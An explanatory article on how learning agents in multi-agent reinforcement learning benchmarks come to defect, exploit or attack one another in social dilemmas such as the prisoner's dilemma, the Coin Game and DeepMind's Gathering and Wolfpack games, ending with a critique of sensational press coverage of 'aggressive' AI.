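# Competitive and exploitative behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks

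## What counts as competitive or exploitative behaviour among learning agents?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its benchmarks are mostly games: grid worlds in which players collect apples or hunt prey, board and card games, video games and, more recently, text games played by language models. In many of these games, agents have learned to knock out rivals, exhaust a shared resource or free-ride on the work of others, though no one programmed them to. Classifying this behaviour requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and rather more from game theory.

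### Learning from reward, alone and in company

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent usually doesn't know at first how the environment works or how it assigns rewards, so it has to learn by acting. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the default in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

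With several agents the standard model is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. At each moment the game is in some state, for instance the position of every player and every apple on the map. Each player receives an observation of that state, usually a partial one, such as the patch of map in front of it. All players then act at the same time. Their joint action, together with chance, determines the next state, and every player collects a reward of its own. Player i's long-term payoff from a starting state s is the expected discounted sum

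Vᵢ(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward to player i at step t and γ is the discount factor. The expectation runs over everybody's actions. A policy therefore has no fixed worth: it earns one amount beside these co-players and another amount beside those.

Games can be classified by how the players' rewards relate to one another. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a shared-reward game, all players receive the same reward, and the only difficulty is coordinating. Mixed-motive games lie between these two, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with football. Teammates who care only about winning have a shared reward. If each is also paid a bonus per goal, the game becomes mixed-motive, since a player may now shoot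 when a pass would be better for the team. If the rival manager then offers a far larger sum to whoever first scores an own goal, the game becomes a social dilemma, because each player can earn more by doing something that makes the team lose.

Mixed motives are the norm. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) reports that 80.6% of two-player games are mixed-motive under one taxonomy. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by combining against the third. Yet machine-learning research long favoured pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues counted citations,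 using keywords as a rough proxy, and found that around 10–15% of multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

In the best-known social dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below come from Leibo and colleagues, with the agent's own payoff first.

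| Prisoner's dilemma | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better reply to either choice. Two players who reason this way end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

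Game theorists give the four payoffs letters. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff of a player who defects against a cooperator, and S the "sucker" payoff of the cooperator on the other side. A game of this form is a social dilemma when it satisfies the following inequalities:

- R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
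- R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than being the only one to cooperate.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
- At least one of T > R, known as greed, and P > S, known as fear.

The third condition ensures that two players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns defecting on each other. In the table above, players who alternated between the 4 and the 0 would average 2 a round, less than the 3 they would get by cooperating. If the temptation payoff were 7 instead of 4, they would average 3.5 and do better by taking turns.

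The last condition does most of the work in what follows, because greed and fear come apart. Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading for each other, each of whom would like the other to swerve. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can settle for a hare alone. The payoffs in Leibo and colleagues yield this comparison:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
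|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

In Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The cooperator's best reply is to keep swerving for a payoff of 1, since a collision leaves both players with 0, so one-sided exploitation can last. In a Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperator yields only 3, compared with 4 for cooperating, so players defect because they expect the other to defect. Defection can therefore be an attempt to profit from a co-player in one game and a precaution against one in another, and a count of defections is not enough to distinguish them.

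### From a single move to a whole policy

In a matrix game, an agent can choose an action labelled "cooperate", but the actions in a grid world, such as stepping forward, turning left and firing a beam, are not cooperative or uncooperative in themselves. Picking an apple harms nobody in a full orchard, for example, but may ruin the orchard if it is the last apple. Leibo and colleagues concluded that cooperation and defection are properties of policies and show only over a long run of actions. They also listed other features that matrix games leave out: cooperativeness comes in degrees, players can see what a co-player has begun to do and respond midway, and they must act on partial information. Agents must also learn how to carry out a choice as well as which choice to make, and learning to carry out one option may be much harder than learning to carry out another. Hitting a moving rival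 with a beam, for instance, takes skill that peaceful apple-picking does not.

Their replacement is the sequential social dilemma, which consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting. Given one policy from each set, R(s) is the long-term payoff to each player, from state s, when both follow the cooperative policy. P(s), T(s) and S(s) are the corresponding payoffs for the other pairings. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four payoffs satisfy the inequalities above in some states.

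Leibo and colleagues classified policies as cooperative or defecting by measuring a behaviour and setting two thresholds. In Gathering, their apple-collecting game, they measured how often an agent fired its beam. Policies below the lower threshold counted as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. A map and its rules are therefore never a social dilemma on their own. Whether a game counts as one also depends on the researcher's choice of measure and thresholds, and a different choice could change the result.

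For larger groups, Du and colleagues compare the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Greed is present if defectors do better when nearly everyone else cooperates, and fear is present if they do better when hardly anyone else does. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) attributes defection to greed in the Cleanup benchmark, where someone has to clear a polluted river before apples grow for anyone, and to fear in a sequential version of the Stag Hunt.

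Researchers also sort these games by what the group stands to lose. In a public goods dilemma such as Cleanup, individuals must give up some reward to provide something everyone enjoys, and they are tempted to leave that to others. In a commons dilemma, the resource already exists and individuals are tempted to take too much of it. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes the selfish act in both cases as bringing an immediate reward, while its effect on the group builds up over a longer period. The delay matters for programs that learn from reward because they can connect an immediate gain to the action that produced it far more easily than a delayed effect.

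Researchers still use the 2017 definition, but in modified form. It assumes that players are interchangeable, whereas many newer environments give them different abilities or rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore states every inequality in the definition twice, once for each player's payoffs.

### Indifference, attack and targeting

An agent can lower its co-players' returns in quite different ways, and much confusion in this field comes from treating them as one.

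The mildest form of exploitative behaviour is ignoring harm to others. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes an orchard where apples regrow faster the more apples remain nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple stays bare until the episode ends. The agent that takes this last apple collects one unit of reward, but everyone loses the regrowth. If twelve agents would have shared that regrowth equally, the taker bears a twelfth of the loss, so it gains by emptying the patch unless doing so destroys more than twelve future apples. The agent has even less reason to hold back if a neighbour may pick whatever it leaves. The harm is a by-product, since the agent would harvest in the same way if its co-players lost nothing.

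Agents can also give up reward to hurt a rival. In the same orchard, they can fire a beam that removes whomever it hits for 25 steps. The hit itself earns nothing, and the agent loses time for picking apples while it chases and aims. It can benefit only from the rival's absence, which leaves more apples for the remaining players. Whether that benefit outweighs the lost picking time depends on how scarce the apples are and how long the rival stays away. Such harm is not always predatory, though, and firing the beam looks the same whether the aim is to exploit the group or protect it. In related laboratory experiments, human participants could pay a fee to fine one another, and a player who penalises over-harvesting may be protecting the group.

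The most specific kind of behaviour targets a particular co-player's weakness or way of learning. In repeated Chicken, for example, suppose one agent always drives straight and its co-player learns from reward. The co-player learns to swerve, because swerving earns it 1 and a collision earns it 0, and the first agent then earns 4 a round. Against another agent that never swerves, the same policy earns 0 every round, so the gain depends on the co-player adapting. Extortion is a more elaborate version, in which a strategy makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. Methods that account for a co-player's future behaviour need not be exploitative, and Du and colleagues list a family of them among the techniques for bringing about cooperation.

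An exploitative policy raises its owner's return by lowering a co-player's, taking advantage of that co-player's restraint, weakness or way of learning. This definition is narrower than "competitive". Two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, who get 1 each, compete, but neither exploits the other. A defector who gets 4 against a cooperator does exploit, because the gain depends on the cooperator's restraint. In the Stag Hunt, a defector who meets a cooperator lowers the cooperator's return but also earns less than it would by cooperating, which is a failure of coordination rather than exploitation. Taking the last apple is merely competitive when every agent grabs what it can, but exploitative when eleven agents hold back and the twelfth lives off the apples they leave.

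### Two misleading words, and the question of intent

"Exploitation" has an older, unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning. An agent "exploits" its knowledge when it picks the action it currently estimates to be best, and "explores" when it tries something else in order to learn. The balance between the two is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off, and it arises even when there is only one agent. "Greedy" also has two meanings. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value, whereas greed in a social dilemma is the difference T − R.

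*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses "greed" and "fear" only for differences between payoffs and expressly sets aside any thought or feeling the words suggest in ordinary English. According to *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, strategies in classical social dilemmas are named as human players would describe their own behaviour. When Leibo and colleagues called a policy aggressive, they meant that it fired the beam often while both agents were in play. They likened their agents' learning to habit formation in animals and said that their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation. Calling a policy exploitative likewise describes its effect on its owner's return and its co-player's, and a policy can have that effect without representing the co-player as someone to be harmed.

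## Why do agents that learn separately come to disregard one another's interests?

Independent learning, a standard way to train several agents, gives each one a learning algorithm designed for a single agent. Each agent then maximises its own reward and treats its co-players as part of the environment. In social dilemmas, this tends to produce agents that defect, even though nobody programs them to prefer defection. This happens partly because of the learning rules and partly because of how co-players behave while they are still learning.

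### What the learning rules leave out

Q-learning keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After every step it corrects that estimate. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, write the correction as

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

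where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Suppose the numbers θ₁ determine agent 1's policy and θ₂ its co-player's. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, define a naive learner as an agent that updates its policy by

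θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where V₁ is agent 1's expected return, δ is the step size, and the gradient ∇ gives the change in θ₁ that raises V₁ fastest. The rule is the same whether the policy is a handful of probabilities or a language model.

The co-player's behaviour affects both updates, because it influences r and V₁. The co-player's reward appears in neither. To see what follows from this, take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. If agent 1 cooperates with probability x and its co-player with probability y, their expected payoffs in a single round are

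V₁ = 1 − x + 3y and V₂ = 1 − y + 3x.

Cooperating lowers agent 1's payoff by one unit and raises its co-player's by three. Because agent 1 updates x only to increase V₁, it ignores the co-player's gain, and x falls to zero whatever the co-player does. If it updated x to increase the sum, V₁ + V₂ = 2 + 2x + 2y, x would rise to one.

Both learning rules thus move an agent toward the best response to its co-player's current behaviour, and in this game defection is the best response to any co-player that doesn't react. Cooperation can be the best response to a co-player that does react, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. An agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 3 a round, whereas one that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round. With these payoffs, cooperating is the best response if the discount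 factor γ is above 1/3. A purely self-interested agent can therefore learn to cooperate if its co-player retaliates soon enough against defection.

### The Coin Game

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced a grid-world game with the same conflict. A red and a blue player move around a 5 × 5 board on which red and blue coins appear one at a time. Whoever steps on a coin gets 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

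Suppose that both colours are equally common and both players equally fast. Two restrained players, who take only their own colour, each collect half the coins and average 0.5 points per coin that appears. Two greedy players also collect half the coins each, which earns them 0.5. But a quarter of all coins are in a given player's colour and end up with its rival, at a cost of 2 points each, so the player loses 0.5 again and averages 0. The same reasoning gives the mixed pairing, with the agent's own points first:

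| Points per coin that appears | Co-player restrained | Co-player greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent restrained** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.75 |
| **Agent greedy** | 0.75, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

Greed raises an agent's own average by 0.25 whether or not the other agent is greedy, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the greedy pair's average at −0.5. That would be right if an agent lost 2 points for every coin its rival took, but it loses points for only half of them.

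Trained agents produced the same ordering of payoffs. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's fixed-length test games, agents averaged 68 points each when both were restrained and 2 points each when both were greedy. When a greedy agent played a restrained one, the greedy agent scored 109 and the restrained agent scored −56.

The game has flaws as a test of cooperation, but the researchers' training experiment isolates the cause of the greed unusually well. Agents that each learned from their own points came to take coins of both colours, while agents that learned from the sum of both agents' points took only their own colour. The board and the learning algorithm were the same, so the difference came from the reward. The same contrast appeared in a modified version of the video game Pong, where an agent gained 1 point for scoring and lost 2 for conceding. Agents trained on their own reward tried to score,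 while agents trained on the sum gently hit the ball back and forth.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then fixed one player's policy in the Coin Game and let a new, self-interested agent learn beside it. The agent learned to take every coin when its co-player was always restrained and, more slowly, when it was always greedy. It learned restraint only beside a player that retaliated. This player kept a running total of what its co-player had gained by departing from the cooperative policy. Once the total passed a threshold, the player turned greedy for long enough to cancel the gain. Against this player, restrained agents earned 65 points in the test games and greedy agents earned 32.

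### Cooperative equilibria that learners seldom reach

If two learners could each become such a retaliating player, they could sustain cooperation without any concern for each other. According to the folk theorem, the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many Nash equilibria, and in some of them both players always cooperate because each would punish a defection. To punish defections, players need some memory of earlier rounds. But even with memory, always defecting is still an equilibrium for both players, and independent learners usually end up there.

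In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996), all the Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They had difficulty against another Q-learner, because it kept changing and had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Agents did best if they remembered more rounds, explored for longer and stored their estimates in a lookup table instead of a recurrent neural network. Waltman and Kaymak report that agents with no memory of earlier rounds always learned to defect in these experiments.

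Foerster and colleagues later measured how naive policy-gradient learners do in the same game. In their version, mutual cooperation pays −1 each, mutual defection pays −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while its co-player gets −3. Each policy set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which is enough to express tit-for-tat. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, with a standard deviation of 0.14. One fully cooperative run and 49 runs of constant defection would produce these figures. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from play, the average was again −1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.00.

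Foerster and colleagues also give the naive learners a score of about 20% for playing tit-for-tat. This can't mean that a fifth of the runs were cooperative, because the average would then have been about −1.8. Their learning rule, LOLA, which accounts for how the co-player will learn, raised the average to −1.06 with exact gradients. In the Coin Game, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

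Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to make cooperation as easy as possible for policy-gradient learners. Their agents remembered the last round, began each game as if both had just cooperated, and had only a 5% chance of the game ending after each round. Human players often find cooperative strategies under comparable conditions. The agents did so reliably only when the researchers lowered the payoff for defecting against a cooperator so far that the game was no longer a dilemma, because cooperating was the better move even in a single round.

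Early training explains much of this disregard. An agent that still chooses at random doesn't respond to what its co-player did, so defection is the best response to it. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) shows that while both players choose at random, Q-learning can settle only on always defecting. Both agents are therefore likely to move toward defection before either has learned to retaliate. After that, an agent that cooperates alone gets the lowest payoff. Mutual cooperation also becomes rare, so the agents have little chance to learn what it leads to.

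Co-players that change as they learn make this worse. The proof that Q-learning finds an optimal policy assumes an environment whose rules stay the same, and a learning co-player breaks that assumption. An agent may try cooperating while its co-player happens to be defecting, lower its estimate of cooperation's value and stop cooperating, even if the co-player would have reciprocated later. Badjatiya and colleagues similarly argue that agents that keep switching policies make short-term gains from exploiting each other, and so learn to overrate selfish play.

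The naive gradient also ignores agent 1's influence on what its co-player learns, because it holds θ₂ fixed. If agent 1's defections lead its co-player to defect in later episodes, agent 1's reward falls, but its update does not connect that fall to its own earlier behaviour.

### When separate learners do cooperate

Defection is not inevitable, even for agents with no memory. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium for such agents, but Waltman and Kaymak proved that independent learners can settle down without each having found a best response to the other, so they need not reach that equilibrium.

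In one analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, the agents are memoryless Q-learners that explore very rarely and have a learning rate of 1, so the Q-value of an action is the last payoff it brought. If both are defecting and only one tries cooperation, it gets the sucker payoff S and goes back to defecting. If both try cooperation in the same round, each gets R, which is more than the P they were getting, and both carry on cooperating. But if one of them then tries defection, it gets T, its co-player gets S, and within a few rounds both are defecting again. The outcome therefore depends on whether two simultaneous experiments with cooperation are more likely than one experiment with defection.

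With Boltzmann exploration, agents try an action less often the worse it looks compared with the alternative. They end up cooperating if R − P > 2(P − S), and the temptation payoff T doesn't matter. The prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1 lies exactly on the boundary. With ε-greedy exploration, agents try a random action at a fixed rate ε however bad it looks. Both agents experimenting at once is then always rarer than one experimenting alone, so they end up defecting.

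In simulations of 500,000 rounds, whether agents learned to cooperate depended on the payoffs, the exploration method and the learning rate. With R = 9, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 1, Boltzmann learners ended up cooperating in at least 48 of 50 runs at every learning rate. With R = 6 and P = 3, they never did. In the first game, ε-greedy learners cooperated in 48 runs at a learning rate of 0.05 and in none at a learning rate of 1.

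Learning settings also affected cooperation in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou, 2011), where Q-learners that remembered one round cooperated more with a high learning rate, a low discount factor and a suitable exploration schedule. Cooperation also increased when an evolutionary search replaced the original payoffs of T = 5, R = 4, P = −2 and S = −3 with internal rewards of 3.81, 1.76, −44.82 and −46.32. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection is now almost as bad as being exploited. The ratio of R − P to P − S rises from 6 to about 31. Waltman and Kaymak's condition favours a higher ratio, although their theorem covers only memoryless agents.

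Cooperation among memoryless agents involves no threat of retaliation. Agents that remember one round can do better with a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. If one of two Pavlov players defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating against a defector, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. Defecting then lowers a player's total discounted payoff if the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

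Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from constant defection to Pavlov if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. As the agents defect, their estimate for defecting falls toward the actual payoff of mutual defection. Once it drops below their inflated estimate for cooperating, they switch to cooperating. The proof concerns self-play, in which both players act from a single table of Q-values and therefore switch together. It does not guarantee that two agents with separate tables will do the same.

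In grid worlds, some agents that appear to disregard others may be failing to foresee the consequences for themselves. Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023), in *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed two independent agents beside a single patch of apples, with the same kind of regrowth as in the orchard of Perolat and colleagues. Some agents learned with DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns to simulate how its surroundings will develop and uses this simulation, called a world model, to improve the policy. When one apple was left, these agents waited for more apples to grow back.

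Agents trained for the same 2,000 episodes with PPO or R2D2, two widely used algorithms without a world model, kept stripping the patch. Saving the last apple served each DreamerV2 agent's own return, and the agents hadn't become considerate of each other. Their simulated futures included attacks on the other agent with a laser beam, and Ríos and colleagues concluded that each perceived the other as a threat. Since the three algorithms differ in other ways too, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the world model.

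Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, fill in the missing term with an estimate. Their agent never sees its co-player's reward. It predicts how the co-player will respond to each of its own possible actions, and then applies its own Q-function with the two players' places swapped:

Qᶜ(s, a₁, a₂) = Q(s, a₁, a₂) + wQ(s, â₂, a₁),

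where â₂ is the predicted response and w is the weight on the co-player's estimated return. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above, where cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives its co-player 3, any weight above 1/3 makes cooperation the better choice. Over five training runs, pairs of these agents reached the highest possible joint payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, including a version with different payoffs for the two players.

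This addition alone leaves an agent open to exploitation. The cooperative agent earned 0.7 a round when it played with an agent trained with PPO, which earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore trained a second policy that subtracts the swapped term instead of adding it. The agent switches to this policy for a fixed number of steps when the co-player's actions have left it with much less reward than cooperation would.

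Two PPO agents earned a combined 2 points a round out of a possible 6. A PPO agent and a switching agent earned a combined 5.99, even when both were learning from scratch. The PPO agent still maximised only its own reward, but its co-player now reacted to its behaviour.

The results were less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of the river-cleaning game Cleanup in which agents can temporarily disable each other with a beam. Two PPO agents earned a joint reward of 14 ± 5. The joint reward was 16 ± 2 when a PPO agent played with a switching agent, and 18 ± 5 when it played with one that always cooperated. These ranges overlap. The switching agent also fired often, and attempted hits over training rose to about 60,000, from about 11,000 between two cooperative agents. The method also works only for two players with the same available actions, because each must be able to take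 the other's place in the Q-function.

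## When does it pay an agent to attack a rival?

An agent that learns only from its own reward has reason to attack its co-players only when attacking raises its own return. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied when attacking does so in the 2017 paper that introduced sequential social dilemmas. They built two grid-world games, Gathering and Wolfpack, varied the settings and measured how agents behaved after training.

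### Two games and a measure of aggression

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. Each apple grows back a fixed number of steps after it is taken. Players can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Tagging a rival this way doesn't directly change either player's score, so the attacker gains only from the rival's absence, as in the orchard game.

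In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance (the capture radius) gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are that close. Leibo and colleagues motivate the larger reward with a story in which a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers, but two wolves can protect it. Defecting in Wolfpack means catching the prey without the partner, which deprives the partner of a reward but isn't an attack.

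Each player learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimated the Q-value of each of eight actions: stepping in four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. Its input was an image of the nearby squares, up to 15 ahead and 10 to each side. The standard network had two hidden layers of 32 units, or about 34,000 parameters if the layers are fully connected. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the main Gathering results are for agents trained for 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes.

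Leibo and colleagues measured aggression in Gathering by dividing the number of times an agent fired by the number of steps for which both players were in the game. Without this division, an agent that tagged its rival quickly and then had nobody to shoot at would look peaceful. The measure counts every shot, including misses and shots fired in self-defence. Even at the end of training, the agents chose 10% of their actions at random, so a peaceful agent would still fire about once every 80 steps.

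### Scarce apples and long absences

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to regrow and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game. Agents fired often when apples regrew slowly and absences were long, and less often when apples were plentiful or absences were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

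The second setting is how long a tagged player stays out of the game. Leibo and colleagues call this the "conflict-cost", though it falls on the victim rather than the attacker, and they report more aggression when it is high. A longer absence gives a successful attacker more time alone with the apples, which makes attacking more attractive. It also makes being tagged worse, so an agent has a second reason to shoot first. Both motives, greed and fear, appeared when the researchers matched aggressive policies with peaceful ones, and most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas.

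For Wolfpack they used a different measure, two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. It equals 1 if only one wolf is present at every capture and 0 if both always are. Joint captures became more common as the bonus and the capture radius increased. Some pairs of wolves cooperated by finding each other first and then hunting together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it.

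### A break-even calculation

A simplified version of Gathering shows why regrowth and removal time matter. The numbers are illustrative, not results from the study. Suppose two agents pick every apple as soon as it regrows and share the apples equally. One then stops picking and spends k steps aiming at its rival, which neither dodges nor fires back. The rival disappears for N steps.

An attacker loses its half of the apples for the k steps it spends aiming, then gains the rival's half for the N steps the rival is away. The two halves are equal, so the attack gains more apples than it loses when N is greater than k. If two hits take 10 steps, a 25-step removal brings a net gain and a 5-step removal brings a net loss.

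This condition holds only if a single agent could pick all the apples. Suppose instead that an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, that aiming takes 10 steps and that the rival stays away for 25. The attacker's gain then depends on how fast apples regrow:

| Apples regrowing per step | Agent's apples per step when sharing | Agent's apples per step when alone | Lost while aiming | Gained while alone | Net result |
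|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

At 0.8 apples per step, the attacker gives up 0.4 apples for each step it spends aiming and gains only 0.1 for each step it spends alone, so the rival would have to stay away for more than 40 steps for the attacker to come out ahead. At one apple per step or more, both agents already pick as fast as they can, so removing the rival gains the attacker nothing.

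Leibo and colleagues attribute the lack of aggression at very high abundance to apples regrowing faster than an individual agent can collect them. In the illustration, regrowth matches one agent's maximum collection rate at 0.5 apples per step, but an agent can still gain by attacking at that rate because each agent is getting only half of what it could pick. The incentive disappears completely only when regrowth reaches 1 apple per step.

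In Gathering, the size of the map can affect the incentive to attack as much as the rules do. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses the game, with about 120 places where apples grow. Apples regrow after 25 steps, and a removed agent is out for 25 steps. Two agents can together pick at most two apples per step, so no more than about 50 of those places would be empty at once. An agent would therefore gain little by removing its only rival.

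More players also weaken the incentive to attack. If n agents share scarce apples equally, an attacker gives up its full share for the k steps it spends aiming but gains only a small part of its victim's share, because the other survivors benefit too. The attacker therefore benefits only if the removal lasts more than k(n − 1) steps. With twelve agents and the 25-step removal used by Perolat and colleagues, it would have to hit its victim within two steps.

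Discounting makes attacks less attractive because the cost comes first and the benefit later. With two agents and scarce apples, the attacker gives up

1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹

and later gains

γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + … + γᵏ⁺ᴺ⁻¹,

both measured in units of the half-share that it normally gets per step. Summing the two series shows that an attack pays when

γᵏ(2 − γᴺ) > 1.

For an attack that takes 10 steps of aiming, this gives the following thresholds:

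| Discount factor γ | Shortest removal that makes the attack pay |
|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 11 steps |
| 0.99 | 12 steps |
| 0.95 | 22 steps |
| 0.90 | no removal is long enough |

The expression in brackets is always less than 2, so an attack can be worthwhile only if γᵏ is greater than one half. If aiming takes 10 steps, attacking is never worthwhile with a discount factor below about 0.933. Even at 0.99, the default in the 2017 experiments, discounting matters if the chase is long. An attack that takes 50 steps is worthwhile only if it removes the rival for at least 106 steps.

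### Patience, practice and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents' discount factor, which sets how much weight they give to later rewards. Agents with a higher discount factor attacked more in Gathering, consistent with the calculation. When apples were very abundant, even these agents did not learn to attack.

A higher discount factor also led to more lone captures in Wolfpack. This is harder to explain, because a patient wolf would seem to have more reason to wait for its partner and the larger reward. Leibo and colleagues' explanation, that the benefit of tagging is delayed, applies only to Gathering.

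Another experiment increased the amount of past experience each agent stored and learned from, from the default of 100,000 steps (100 episodes) to a million. Agents with the larger store defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that experience of the other player helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps it aim, and that it helps wolves learn to hunt together. In the break-even calculation, a rival that dodges well makes k larger. But a larger store also contains older steps, from a time when the co-player behaved differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of older data from the effect of more data.

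Agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary of the research, adds that these agents fired more in Gathering at every level of scarcity tested.

The researchers attribute this to different behaviours being difficult in the two games. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples with little regard for where the other player is, but it has to track that player to hit it, so defecting well takes a more capable network. In Wolfpack, a wolf can catch the prey without paying attention to its partner, but must coordinate its movements with another wolf to make a joint capture. A larger network therefore helps with attacking in Gathering and with cooperating in Wolfpack.

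This explanation fits the results, but the study compared only two network sizes and didn't test it directly, for instance by making the beam easier to aim. If it is right, the larger networks attacked more because they were better at difficult behaviours, not because they were more hostile. In Gathering, attacking was both difficult and rewarding when apples were scarce.

### How the press reported "aggressive" AI

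The 2017 paper describes some of the policies learned in Gathering as "highly aggressive", meaning that they used the beam often. Quartz (*Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful*) and HuffPost UK (*Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants*) repeated the phrase in their headlines, and HuffPost UK presented the research as an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines. ScienceAlert opened with the Terminator films and said that DeepMind turned aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose".

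The agents in Gathering could not detect that they were losing, because their input was an image of the squares around them, with no score. Each agent was rewarded for the apples it collected, regardless of how many its rival collected. In a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, Leibo explained that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intentions. ScienceAlert wrote about "DeepMind" as if one system had beaten the world's best Go players, learned to imitate human speech and then learned to collect apples, but the players in Gathering were two small networks trained for that game. Quartz reported 40 million rounds of play, but the paper gives 40 million steps, with 1,000 steps in each episode.

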